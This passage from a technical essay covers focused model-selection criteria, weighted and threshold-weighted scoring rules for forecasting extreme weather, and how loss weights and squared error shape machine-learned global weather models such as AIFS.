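The wide model has 11 parameters for 14 observations, so bias estimates based on it are noisy. For the Chiles winner the estimated squared bias is zero, but the variances imply that the estimated bias has a standard error of about four species, so a real bias of two or three species could easily go unnoticed. Picking the lowest of 113 noisy scores also favours models whose scores are low by luck, which is the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law. On the second question, the average probability was 15.7% under the AFIC model and between 21% and 22% under the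 wide model and the AIC and BIC choices. Three of the 14 islands, or 21%, actually had more than 30 species. This doesn't support the AFIC choice, but it is not decisive, since AFIC targets the error on each island and not the error of the average.

### Whether a model for one question is fit for others

A model chosen for one quantity may be unfit for others. Claeskens and Hjort accept this and deny that it is a defect. In *Focussed Information Criteria for the Linear Hazard Regression Model* (2008, reposted in 2026), a chapter on survival analysis, Hjort writes that it is "not a paradox" if one model is better for short lifetimes and another for long ones. Leaving out a variable causes a large bias where that variable matters and almost none elsewhere, so the best compromise between bias and variance depends on the quantity being estimated.

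In comments published alongside the method when it first appeared, the statisticians Ishwaran and Rao treated model selection as a search for exactly those coefficients that are not zero. Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Rejoinder to the discussants*, replied that for many purposes nobody would care whether a coefficient was 0.01 or zero, and that estimating it could make predictions worse. When a study is about a particular coefficient, the analyst can choose it as the quantity to estimate. Their example is Hjort's earlier analysis of 500-metre speed skating, which had seven parameters per championship. The sport's delegates cared about only one, the average difference between finishing on the inner and the outer track. It came to 0.06 seconds, and the Olympic rules changed as a result, so that skaters at the 1998 Games raced the distance twice.

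The reply is convincing as long as people use each model only for the question it was selected to answer, but models tend to be reused for other questions. A hospital that selects a model for one-year survival may well go on to use it for three-year survival, and the FIC score for one year doesn't show how well that will work.

*Focused Information Criteria for Semiparametric Linear Hazard Regression* (Gandy and Hjort, 2009) gives an idea of the possible harm. Gandy and Hjort compared 729 models on data from 312 patients with a rare liver disease. The models differed in whether each of six variables had an effect that changed over time, a constant effect or no effect. Gandy and Hjort selected models for the accumulated risk of death after one year and after three years, averaged over 100 simulated patients, all 50-year-old men with oedema (swelling from fluid).

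| | Score at one year | Score at three years |
|---|---|---|
| Best model for one year | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Best model for three years | at least 0.019 | 0.054 |
| Full model | 0.029 | 0.080 |

At three years, the model that scored best at one year is only about 4% worse than the best model. The best three-year model is not among the top ten at one year, so its score there is at least a quarter worse than the best. The one-year model contains everything in the three-year model, plus time-varying effects for sex and for a blood-clotting measure. Someone who needed a single model for both horizons would lose little by choosing the larger one, but would have to score both models at both horizons to know this.

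Using a separate model for each question may give inconsistent answers. If the one-year and three-year survival probabilities come from different models, the three-year estimate could be higher, even though the probability of survival cannot increase over time. AFIC avoids this by selecting one model for both, but it accounts only for the quantities the user lists.

### What the scores depend on

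FIC replaces a generic proxy with an estimate of the error in the quantity of interest, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the wide model. FIC judges a candidate's bias by comparing it with the wide model, so it misses any bias the two share. Claeskens and colleagues tested how sensitive the rankings were to the wide model in a study of body fat in Antarctic minke whales, where the wide model had been chosen after long discussions in the International Whaling Commission's scientific committee. Moderate changes to the wide model had little effect on the ranking of the candidates, but they did not fully investigate larger changes.

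With a sound wide model, selection by FIC gives more precise estimates than selection by AIC over large parts of the range of possible true parameter values, but not everywhere. Confidence intervals that ignore the selection step are too narrow, whichever criterion the analyst used.

Squared error may be the wrong loss even for the right quantity, as it was for the bread shop. Claeskens and Hjort mention flood forecasting, where underestimating the water level can do more damage than overestimating it. For such cases they describe a version of FIC that uses the "linex" loss, $e^{cu}-cu-1$, where $u$ is the estimate minus the truth. With $c=-1$, the loss is 0.72 for an estimate that is 1 too low and 0.37 for one that is 1 too high. When the estimate is off by 2, the losses are 4.39 and 1.14, respectively.

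The same approach can set a model's tuning parameters. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, normally uses one penalty strength for every prediction. Hellton and Hjort developed a version in 2018 that selects a different strength for each person, and Claeskens and Hjort report that this can reduce the average prediction error. They leave it to future research to work out how to build a stated quantity into boosting and neural networks.

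## Giving extra weight to extreme events in probabilistic forecasts

Flood and storm forecasters care more about a few extreme days than about the many ordinary ones. They can build this into training by multiplying each day's loss by a weight that depends on what happened, so that errors on stormy days count for more. But if the model forecasts probabilities, an exaggerated probability can then score better than the true one.

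Suppose the true chance of a gale tomorrow is 10%, and developers use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They give days with a gale a weight of 9 and other days a weight of 1. A forecaster who states a probability $q$ then has an expected score of

$$0.1\times 9(1-q)^2+0.9\times q^2 = 0.9(1-q)^2+0.9q^2,$$

which is lowest at $q=0.5$. Stating 50% scores 0.45, while stating the true 10% scores 0.74. Without the weights, the true probability scores 0.09 and the exaggerated one 0.25. A harbour that stops its cranes whenever the chance of a gale reaches 30% would stop them on every such day, although a gale comes on only one in ten. Classifiers that give a rare class extra weight in training overstate its probability for the same reason.

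The same thing happens to forecasts of a whole distribution. Let $g(y)$ be the true density of the outcome $y$, and multiply a proper score by a weight $w(y)$. The forecast density with the best expected score is then

$$f(y)=\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

instead of $g(y)$, so the weighted score is improper unless the weight is constant. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, credit this result to Gneiting and Ranjan. Counting an outcome nine times affects the average score in the same way as having it occur nine times as often. The best forecast is therefore the correct one for an imaginary climate with nine times as many gales for each calm day.

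For example, suppose tomorrow's wind speed has a normal distribution with a mean of 8 metres per second (m/s) and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. With a weight of $e^{y/4}$, an outcome that is 4 m/s stronger counts about 2.7 times as much. The forecast that scores best is then a normal distribution with the same spread but a mean of 9 m/s, which is 1 m/s too high.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on the days when something extreme happened is a special case of weighting, with a weight of 1 on those days and 0 on the rest. It rewards forecasters who always predict disaster, because nobody checks their forecasts when no disaster comes. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Newspapers judge forecasts this way when they look for the economists who predicted a financial crash. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives an example from retail,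 in which strawberries sell out by midday and people then ask how good the demand forecast was.

To show how misleading this can be, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and states the correct distribution. The "extremist" knows it too but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

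The perfect forecaster looks bad on these cases because a very high outcome is usually partly due to luck. In this simulation, only a third of the variance is predictable. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. If most of the variance were predictable, the perfect forecaster would do better than the extremist on the extreme cases as well. Grouping cases by the forecast avoids this problem even when predictability is low. For instance, an evaluator can count how often the event occurred on all the days when its forecast chance was 30%.

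Similar problems arise with real forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of record heat over land in 2022, including those from WeatherNext 2, an AI model that produces an ensemble, or set of possible forecasts, and from a statistically corrected physics-based ensemble from the European weather centre ECMWF. On the records that occurred, these two did about equally well. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, between 9% and 17% of these records exceeded every member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble, and between 9% and 16% exceeded every member of the corrected one. An evaluator who looked only at days with a record would have missed that the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. Three days ahead, only 0.72 records occurred for each one its probabilities implied, compared with 0.97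 for WeatherNext 2.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Forecasters can emphasise extremes without losing propriety if they put the weight in a different place. The usual starting point is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for forecasts of a whole distribution:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome $y$ will be at most $z$, and $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if $y\le z$ and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the event $y\le z$, and the CRPS integrates this score over all thresholds $z$. A lower CRPS is better. If the forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

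The threshold-weighted version, or twCRPS, puts a weight $w(z)$ inside the integral. The most common choice is a weight of 1 above some threshold $\tau$ and 0 below it, which gives

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}_\tau(F,y)=\int_{\tau}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The threshold $\tau$ can come from a decision users face. In an example from *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), users need to know about temperatures above 40°C, so $\tau$ is 40.

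Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to winds of 8 and 12 m/s, and the wind turns out to be 11. The squared term is 0.25 everywhere between 8 and 12, so the CRPS is 1. With $\tau=10$, only the range from 10 to 12 counts, and the twCRPS is 0.5. If the wind turns out to be 9, the twCRPS is still 0.5, because the forecast gave a 50% chance to a wind of 12 m/s that did not occur. An evaluator who dropped all days with observed winds below 10 m/s would not have penalised that false alarm.

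The twCRPS stays proper because its weights apply to thresholds fixed in advance and do not depend on the outcome. In the gale example, a weight of 9 on the threshold multiplies the score by 9 whether or not there is a gale, so the best report remains 10%. The table gives scores from Lerch and colleagues' simulation, with an additional "uninformed" forecaster who knows only the overall distribution of outcomes.

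| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | twCRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The twCRPS correctly ranks the extremist last, but it gives the perfect forecaster and the uninformed one nearly the same score. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecast than tests using unweighted scores.

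The twCRPS is also unaffected by the shape of the forecast below the threshold. Two forecasts that agree above 10 m/s get the same score even if one is badly wrong about ordinary days. This may be acceptable in an evaluation that also reports the CRPS, but training a model on the twCRPS alone does little to make it accurate on ordinary days.

*Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023), a guide to scoring software, describes another proper option. It scores only the cases in which the extreme event occurred, but compares the outcome with the forecast's distribution given that the event occurs. This removes the reward for exaggeration, but it also ignores the probability the forecast gave the event, so a forecaster who gave a gale a 1% chance can score as well as one who gave it 90%.

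### Wind speeds at 124 UK stations

In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2025), Wessel, Ferro and colleagues had earlier tested both kinds of weighting in training. They forecast wind speed two days ahead at 124 UK weather stations, starting from the Met Office's global ensemble, which runs a physics-based model 18 times from slightly different initial conditions. Such ensembles are often biased or have the wrong spread, so weather services correct them by post-processing, which adjusts a model's outputs without changing the model.

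The correction was a standard method called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). It forecasts a normal distribution cut off at zero, with location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$ given by

$$\mu=\alpha+\beta m+\text{season},\qquad \log\sigma=\kappa+\delta s+\text{season},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 18 runs. Each seasonal term has two coefficients, so eight numbers have to describe both calm days and storms. Wessel and colleagues divided the stations into four groups with similar winds and fitted one model to each. They trained on April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on January 2021 to March 2022. They also tried a second distribution, the truncated logistic.

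#### Training on an improper loss

They first multiplied the CRPS by a weight that depended on the observed wind speed, adapting a scheme that Hess and Boers had proposed for single-number forecasts of heavy rain. The weight was 1 above the 90th percentile and fell exponentially below it.

On the test data, the new model's weighted loss was 9.5% lower than that of a model trained on the plain CRPS. Its CRPS was also 26% better on the test days with extreme winds. But it forecast extremes far too often, because the weighted loss rewarded exaggerating them. Over all test days, its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed the 90th percentile was 18% worse. Checking the weighted loss on new data did not reveal the problem, because that loss had improved there too.

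#### Training on the twCRPS

Training on the twCRPS had smaller effects. Compared with training on the plain CRPS, it improved the twCRPS on the test data by an average of about 0.8% (at most about 1.4%) with the threshold at the 80th percentile, and by about 1.3% (at most about 2.5%) at the 90th. The gains were largest at sheltered inland stations and smallest on exposed coasts, where the winds are strongest.

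The overall CRPS got worse. At the 90th percentile, the average loss was 3.64% with the truncated normal distribution and 2.85% with the truncated logistic. Since the CRPS is the sum of a part above the threshold and a part below it, the part below must have worsened by more than the total did. Losses on the CRPS increased almost linearly with gains on the twCRPS. Wessel and colleagues call this a trade-off between the body of the distribution and its tail.

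The training threshold matters a good deal. For the truncated normal distribution, the table shows the change in the Brier score at different wind speeds. Positive numbers are improvements over training on the plain CRPS.

| Event to forecast: wind above the | Trained with threshold at 80th percentile | Trained with threshold at 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 70th percentile | −0.62% | −3.34% |
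| 80th percentile | −0.26% | −1.93% |
| 85th percentile | +0.14% | −0.97% |
| 90th percentile | +0.52% | +0.10% |
| 95th percentile | +0.52% | +0.27% |

The model with the lower threshold does better in every row, even for winds above the 90th and 95th percentiles. This may be because it had about twice as many days above its threshold to learn from. With the truncated logistic distribution, training at the 90th percentile made the Brier score slightly worse even at the 90th and 95th percentiles. A user who wanted better warnings for one particular wind speed could therefore get worse forecasts at that speed as well as on ordinary days. On the twCRPS, each model generally did well near its own training threshold, but all lost skill near the 99th percentile, where there were few observations.

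Training on the twCRPS also needs a lot of data. Wessel and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of stations and compared the two ways of training on each set. Only the larger sets gave consistent gains on the twCRPS, and the sets had to be larger still when the threshold was higher or there was only one year of training data. Models for single stations gained little, although their calibration for extreme winds generally improved.

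#### Why the choice of proper score makes a difference

As with Patton's straight lines, the choice of score matters here partly because the model is too simple. No setting of EMOS's eight parameters is likely to fit both calm days and storms exactly, so the score determines how the errors are split between them.

When data are limited, the choice of score can affect parameter estimates even if the model family is right. Wessel and colleagues simulated 1,000 outcomes from a mixture of two distributions, one with a parameter for the body's location and the other with a parameter for the tail's heaviness. When they estimated both parameters together, using the CRPS gave a good estimate of the body's location but not of the tail's heaviness, and using the twCRPS did the reverse.

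### Two remedies

Wessel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the gains on extremes at a lower cost to ordinary days. One was to train on a mixed loss,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{twCRPS}_\tau(F,y),$$

which gives thresholds below $\tau$ a weight of 1 and those above it a weight of $1+\gamma$. With $\gamma=20$ and the truncated normal distribution, the twCRPS was nearly as good as with pure twCRPS training, but the loss of CRPS fell from 3.64% to 1.58%. With the truncated logistic it fell from 2.85% to 1.75%. On the most exposed coasts, the mixed loss even gave a better twCRPS than the pure one.

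A mixing weight of 20 is less extreme than it looks because the twCRPS is usually small. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecaster has a CRPS of 0.46 and a twCRPS of 0.018. Multiplying the twCRPS by 20 gives 0.36, which is close to the CRPS.

The other remedy was to train two models separately, one on the CRPS and one on the twCRPS, and average their forecast probabilities:

$$F_{\text{pool}}=\lambda F_{\text{CRPS}}+(1-\lambda)F_{\text{twCRPS}}.$$

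This is a linear pool. If the first model gives a 10% chance of a gale and the second gives 20%, a pool with $\lambda=0.6$ gives 14%. In Wessel and colleagues' tests, this value of $\lambda$ kept most of the improvement on the twCRPS and avoided most of the loss on the CRPS.

The formula for the CRPS explains why pooling works better than a simple compromise. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F_{\text{pool}},y)=\lambda\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F_{\text{CRPS}},y)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F_{\text{twCRPS}},y)-\lambda(1-\lambda)\int(F_{\text{CRPS}}-F_{\text{twCRPS}})^2dz.$$

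The last term can only lower the score, so the pool's score is always at least as good as the weighted average of its members' scores. The same holds for the twCRPS. With $\lambda=0.6$, the pool therefore has at most 40% of the 3.64% loss, or about 1.5%, and at least 40% of the gain.

A pool lets forecasters change the balance later without retraining, whereas a mixed loss requires a new model for each value of $\gamma$. But pooling widens the forecast distribution, which can make forecasts worse if the members already have the right spread. Wessel and colleagues tried varying $\lambda$ according to how close the ensemble mean was to the threshold, but this did not perform substantially better than fixing it at 0.6.

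### Whether flexible models avoid the trade-off

If the trade-off comes from a model that is too simple, it should be smaller for a neural network. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) tested this on winter winds in the Netherlands. They trained EMOS models and convolutional neural networks, which can use the pattern of forecast winds around a station. Most of their models used a weight that rises smoothly with wind speed instead of jumping at a threshold. They searched for weights on the Pareto front between the CRPS and the twCRPS above 12 m/s.

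For the linear models, training with a sharp threshold at 12 m/s gave very good forecasts above 15 m/s, but at lower speeds the Brier score was up to about 50% worse than with ordinary training. The best networks improved above 12 m/s and stayed about as good below it.

This is weaker evidence for flexible models than it first appears, because the networks used a much milder weight. By the fitted formula, the best weight for the networks counts thresholds near 20 m/s only about 1.6 times as much as thresholds near zero. For one of the linear models, the ratio is about 50. When Hakvoort and colleagues swapped the weights, the linear model with the mild weight performed almost the same as with ordinary training. The networks with the steep weight got worse at nearly all wind speeds and did not improve on extremes. Networks may therefore still need data from ordinary days to learn to forecast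 storms, and a weight that works for one kind of model may harm another.

Switching to a better model also helped more than changing the weights. Moving from a linear model to a network improved the Brier score by about 10% to 15%, while a well-chosen weight improved the network's score by about 5%. Above 17 m/s, though, the linear model with the sharp threshold was still the best.

### Training for calibration in the tail

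A forecast can have a low twCRPS and still give unreliable probabilities for extreme events. Good overall calibration does not rule this out, because errors in the tail may involve too few days to show up. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) therefore defines calibration separately for the tail. In practice, forecasters choose a threshold and check that it is exceeded as often as the forecasts imply, and that the sizes of the exceedances match the forecast distribution. For example, if the stated chances of a wind above 12.5 m/s add up to 50 over a winter, about 50 such winds should occur, and about half of them should be stronger than the forecast median for winds above 12.5 m/s.

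In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) added to the CRPS a penalty for failing these checks. They compared adding this penalty with adding the twCRPS at the same 124 UK stations, with forecasts three days ahead and a threshold of 12.5 m/s. They used three kinds of model: EMOS, a neural network that outputs a truncated normal distribution, and a generative neural network that produces samples without assuming a particular distribution shape. The table uses a mixing weight of 5 and shows the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone.

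| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | −4.77 | −1.16 | −187 | +65 |
| EMOS | twCRPS | −0.09 | +0.12 | −14 | +45 |
| Network | Tail penalty | −0.12 | −0.73 | −16 | +2 |
| Network | twCRPS | −0.11 | +0.28 | +10 | +49 |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −0.98 | −2.03 | −42 | +57 |
| Generative network | twCRPS | −0.15 | +0.43 | +1 | +49 |

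EMOS was already well calibrated overall, so the 187% increase in its miscalibration was from a small base, and it was smaller in absolute terms than the 65% improvement in the tail. The two additions are on different scales, so a mixing weight of 5 does not give them the same strength. Even so, adding the twCRPS looks like the better default here. It improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% in all three kinds of model and worsened the CRPS by at most 0.15%. The tail penalty improved tail calibration more in two of the three but made the twCRPS worse in all of them.

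The penalty has to cover both how often exceedances occur and how large they are. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only the sizes, the sizes matched better but every other measure became much worse. This resembles the forecaster's dilemma, because a penalty on sizes alone ignores false alarms.

Greater flexibility alone did not produce reliable tails. Wessel and colleagues trained the first kind of network 100 times on the plain CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were badly miscalibrated there. Choosing the network with the lowest CRPS would therefore have left tail calibration largely to chance. Both additions to the loss greatly reduced the variation in tail calibration.

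Plain CRPS training is sometimes enough. WeatherNext 2, the AI model in the study of record heat, was trained on the CRPS and was well calibrated even for records. The uncorrected ECMWF ensemble underestimated them, with 1.48 records occurring for each one its probabilities implied. Wessel and colleagues studied only one year of temperatures, and the ranking of models on records depended partly on which dataset they treated as the truth, though measurements from weather stations supported the AI models. Extra terms in the loss may do harm when a model's tail is already well calibrated. In the wind experiments, the networks with the best tail calibration before the extra training gained the least from it, and some got slightly worse.

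## Loss weights and lost detail in machine-learned weather forecasts

The wind models at the UK stations each forecast one quantity. A machine-learned model of the global weather predicts many quantities with a single network, and one loss must cover them all. AIFS, ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. To forecast further, it repeatedly uses its own predictions as input. It predicts five quantities (temperature, humidity, two components of wind, and geopotential, which measures the height of a pressure level) at 13 heights, plus 24 others such as rainfall and cloud cover. On its grid of 542,080 points, that makes about 48 million numbers per step.

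The training loss is a weighted sum of squared errors,

$$L=\sum_{i} a_i\sum_{v,p} s_v\,w_p\,(\hat x_{i,v,p}-x_{i,v,p})^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the area around grid point $i$, $s_v$ is the weight of variable $v$, and $w_p$ is the weight of pressure level $p$. Most variables are first rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, which removes the effect of units.

### Weights set by hand

Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, list the variable weights. Some of them are:

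| Variable | Weight $s_v$ |
|---|---|
| Geopotential | 12 |
| Surface pressure | 10 |
| Temperature at pressure levels | 6 |
| Temperature 2 m above ground | 1 |
| East-west wind at pressure levels | 0.8 |
| Humidity at pressure levels | 0.6 |
| Total precipitation | 0.025 |
| Runoff | 0.005 |

With these weights, an error of one standard deviation in rainfall adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.05 standard deviations in geopotential near the ground. The developers chose the weights by trial so that the variables the model feeds back into itself would contribute about equally to the loss, except for vertical wind and soil moisture, which they deliberately gave less weight. Geopotential probably needs a large weight because it changes smoothly and is easy to predict six hours ahead, so its errors are small.

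Developers can set loss weights partly by formula. In FastNet, a model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025), each variable's weight includes a factor of one divided by the variance of its six-hour changes. If one field typically changes by 0.1 units in six hours and another by 0.5, the formula gives the first 25 times the weight. The developers still set some weights by hand, such as 1 for temperature near the ground and 0.1 for every other surface variable. FastNet's forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, were relatively poor, and Dunstan and colleagues suspect that the weights are the cause.

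Equal contributions to the loss are a convenient starting point, but they are unrelated to what users need. A hydrologist who uses AIFS for rainfall and a pilot who uses it for high-altitude winds would presumably choose different weights.

### The stratosphere in AIFS

The weights for height caused a more visible problem. The first AIFS paper (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) used weights that fell linearly with height, so the highest levels contributed little to the loss. AIFS beat IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, by around 10% on many scores in the lower atmosphere, but IFS was better at 50 hPa, about 20 km up in the stratosphere. Lang and colleagues attributed this to the weights and expected better ones to improve the stratospheric forecasts.

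The next version tested that prediction. Its level weights follow

$$w=\max(\text{pressure}/1000,\ 0.2),$$

with pressure in hPa, so no level has a weight below 0.2. The table compares this with the purely linear rule. The shares are each level's part of the total over the 13 levels.

| Level | Approximate height | Linear weight | Weight with floor | Share, linear | Share with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
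| 50 hPa | 20 km | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 hPa | 16 km | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 200 hPa | 12 km | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 500 hPa | 5.5 km | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| 1000 hPa | near the ground | 1 | 1 | 16.6% | 15.8% |

The floor quadruples the weight at 50 hPa and reduces the lower levels' share by only about 5%. This reduction does little harm if the lower levels already have ample weight.

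Forecasts at both 50 and 100 hPa improved. In tests on 2023 data, temperature forecasts at 100 hPa overtook those of IFS, while wind forecasts at 50 hPa still trailed, but by much less than before. Moldovan and colleagues attribute these gains to the floor. They found no general decline in skill lower in the atmosphere, and scores across variables, levels and forecast lengths improved by around 4% to 6%.

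#### What else changed

The floor was one of several changes. The developers also

- added two years to the main training data, which now run from 1979 to 2022;
- extended the final training on ECMWF's operational data from 2019–2020 to 2016–2022;
- changed the training schedule, including a higher learning rate;
- added outputs such as soil moisture, snowfall and solar radiation;
- limited some outputs to physically possible values.

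The journal version of the paper, *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026), reports a controlled comparison in which the additional data accounted for most of the improvement in the upper air. The floor cannot explain the gains from 200 hPa down, because those levels kept their old weights, and more data probably helped the stratosphere too. The general improvement could also hide a slight loss of accuracy that the floor caused at the lower levels.

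The largest gain, up to 12% for precipitation, came from the limits on outputs. The old model often forecast drizzle on dry days, and sometimes negative rain. In the new one, a final step replaces negative rainfall with zero, so the network can output any negative number for a dry day instead of exactly zero. When Moldovan and colleagues retrained the model without this step, its precipitation forecasts were about as good as the old version's. They did not describe a similar test for the floor.

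#### Evidence from the ensemble version

A second model provides a rough comparison. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of an ensemble model on a CRPS-based loss. One used a grid spacing of about 110 km and the floor of 0.2, and the other used a spacing of about 30 km and purely linear weights.

The finer model forecast most variables better than the coarse one, especially near the ground, but it did somewhat worse at 100 hPa and above. The missing floor is the most likely explanation, because it is hard to see why a finer grid would improve forecasts nearly everywhere else but worsen them in the stratosphere. However, the developers also trained the finer model with two ensemble members instead of four, which may have affected the results.

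The floor did not solve the problem. Both versions could do worse than the IFS ensemble at 100 hPa and above. In forecasts of up to 46 days, the coarse model was significantly worse than IFS in the stratosphere, even with the floor. Lang and colleagues believe the model is highly sensitive to the vertical weights and plan to revise them.

Some of the apparent weakness may also come from the choice of reference. Developers usually check forecasts against an "analysis", an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that ECMWF produces using IFS. The first AIFS had larger temperature errors than IFS at 100 hPa in the northern mid-latitudes and beyond when checked against the analysis, but smaller errors when checked against weather balloon measurements.

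The stratosphere is nonetheless a fairly convincing case of loss weights harming the outputs that receive little weight. The developers attributed the problem to the weights before they changed them, and results from two models support that explanation. In small, flexible classifiers, the effect of loss weights can fade with longer training, but the weights still seem to matter in AIFS-CRPS, which has 229 million parameters and trained for hundreds of thousands of steps.

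### Why squared error favours blurred forecasts

Developers can raise the weight of a neglected level, but the loss omits some qualities of a forecast, including realistic sharpness. Real weather maps contain fine detail such as fronts and compact storms. AIFS and other models trained on squared error lose this detail as they forecast further ahead.

Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of two neighbouring grid squares, with equal probability, and the value in the other square will be 0. A forecast that puts the full storm in the wrong square has an error of 1 in each square, for a total squared error of 2. Forecasting no storm gives a total of only 1. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm is counted as an error once where it occurred and again where it was forecast.

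A forecast that puts the full storm in one square is right half the time, so its average error is also 1. The forecast with the lowest average error, 0.5, puts a storm of strength 0.5 in both squares, although two half-strength storms never occur together.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a general version of the argument. Let the true value $Y$ vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Let the forecast $X$ also vary around zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. The expected squared error is

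$$E(X-Y)^2=E(X^2)+E(Y^2)-2E(XY)=\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho.$$

This equals $(\sigma-\rho)^2+1-\rho^2$, so it is lowest at $\sigma=\rho$. Unless the forecast is perfect, it must vary less than the real weather to minimize the error.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Error with realistic variation ($\sigma=1$) | Lowest error ($\sigma=\rho$) | Variation lost | Increase in root mean squared error from staying realistic |
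|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 70% | 24% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with 40% too little variation scores 0.64, which is better than the 0.80 for a forecast with realistic variation. At a correlation of 0.3, the realistic forecast is worse than predicting the long-term average every day, which scores 1.

The same effect can mislead people who compare models. A realistic model with a correlation of 0.65 has a squared error of 0.70, while a blurred model with a correlation of only 0.6 has a lower error of 0.64. Shrinking the first model's forecasts too, by multiplying them by 0.65, would reduce its error to 0.58. Physics-based models generally keep their detail, so a comparison on squared error alone gives blurred machine-learned models an advantage. Subich and colleagues report that the developers of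 GraphCast, a widely used model from Google DeepMind, ran extensive checks with optimally blurred forecasts to show that smoothing did not explain its lead.

#### Which details disappear

A weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, and the formula applies to each length separately. Forecasts of waves thousands of kilometres long stay highly correlated with the truth for days, so they lose little amplitude. Waves of a few hundred kilometres soon become hard to predict, so training reduces their amplitude in the forecast.

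Subich and colleagues saw this in a coarse version of GraphCast. At wavelengths of about 400 km, the network quickly learned to shrink the waves until their amplitude matched the correlation. It then made them larger again as it learned to predict them better. When training moved on to forecasts of up to three days, the waves shrank again at the longer lead times.

The lost detail affects quantities that people use. Lang and colleagues found that the first AIFS located tropical cyclones more accurately than IFS but made them too weak on average, though weak storms in the training data may be part of the cause. AIFS version 1.1.0 forecasts too little rain above 10 mm a day, which Moldovan and colleagues attribute to smoothing and a coarser grid. This version also forecasts half-cloudy skies too often. Real skies are most often nearly clear or nearly overcast, and when the two are equally likely,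 a forecast of 50% cloud has the lowest expected squared error.

Whether blurring is a fault depends on how the forecast is used. Predicting the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes expected squared error, and that mean may suit someone who wants one best guess of tomorrow's temperature in one town. But the mean of many possible weather maps is usually not a possible map, so it is a poor guide to how strong a storm will be or how often gales occur.

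Developers can adjust blurring through the training schedule, since training on longer forecasts lowers the error but increases the smoothing. For version 1.1.0, Moldovan and colleagues kept the smoothness of the previous version and gave up some possible gains in score. They call the result a "subjective compromise" between realism and squared error. In *Scale-dependent analysis of the accuracy-activity trade-off in AI weather forecasts*, where "activity" means how much a forecast varies, Seegebrecht (2026) proposes measuring this trade-off separately at each scale.

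### A loss that preserves detail

Subich and colleagues changed the loss itself. For waves of one length, with a true amplitude of 1, the squared error can also be written as

$$\sigma^2+1-2\sigma\rho=(\sigma-1)^2+2\sigma(1-\rho).$$

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude and the second penalises poor correlation. The trouble is the $\sigma$ in the second term, because a forecast can reduce its penalty for poor correlation by shrinking. The corrected loss replaces that $\sigma$ with the larger of $\sigma^2$ and 1:

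$$(\sigma-1)^2+2\max(\sigma^2,1)(1-\rho).$$

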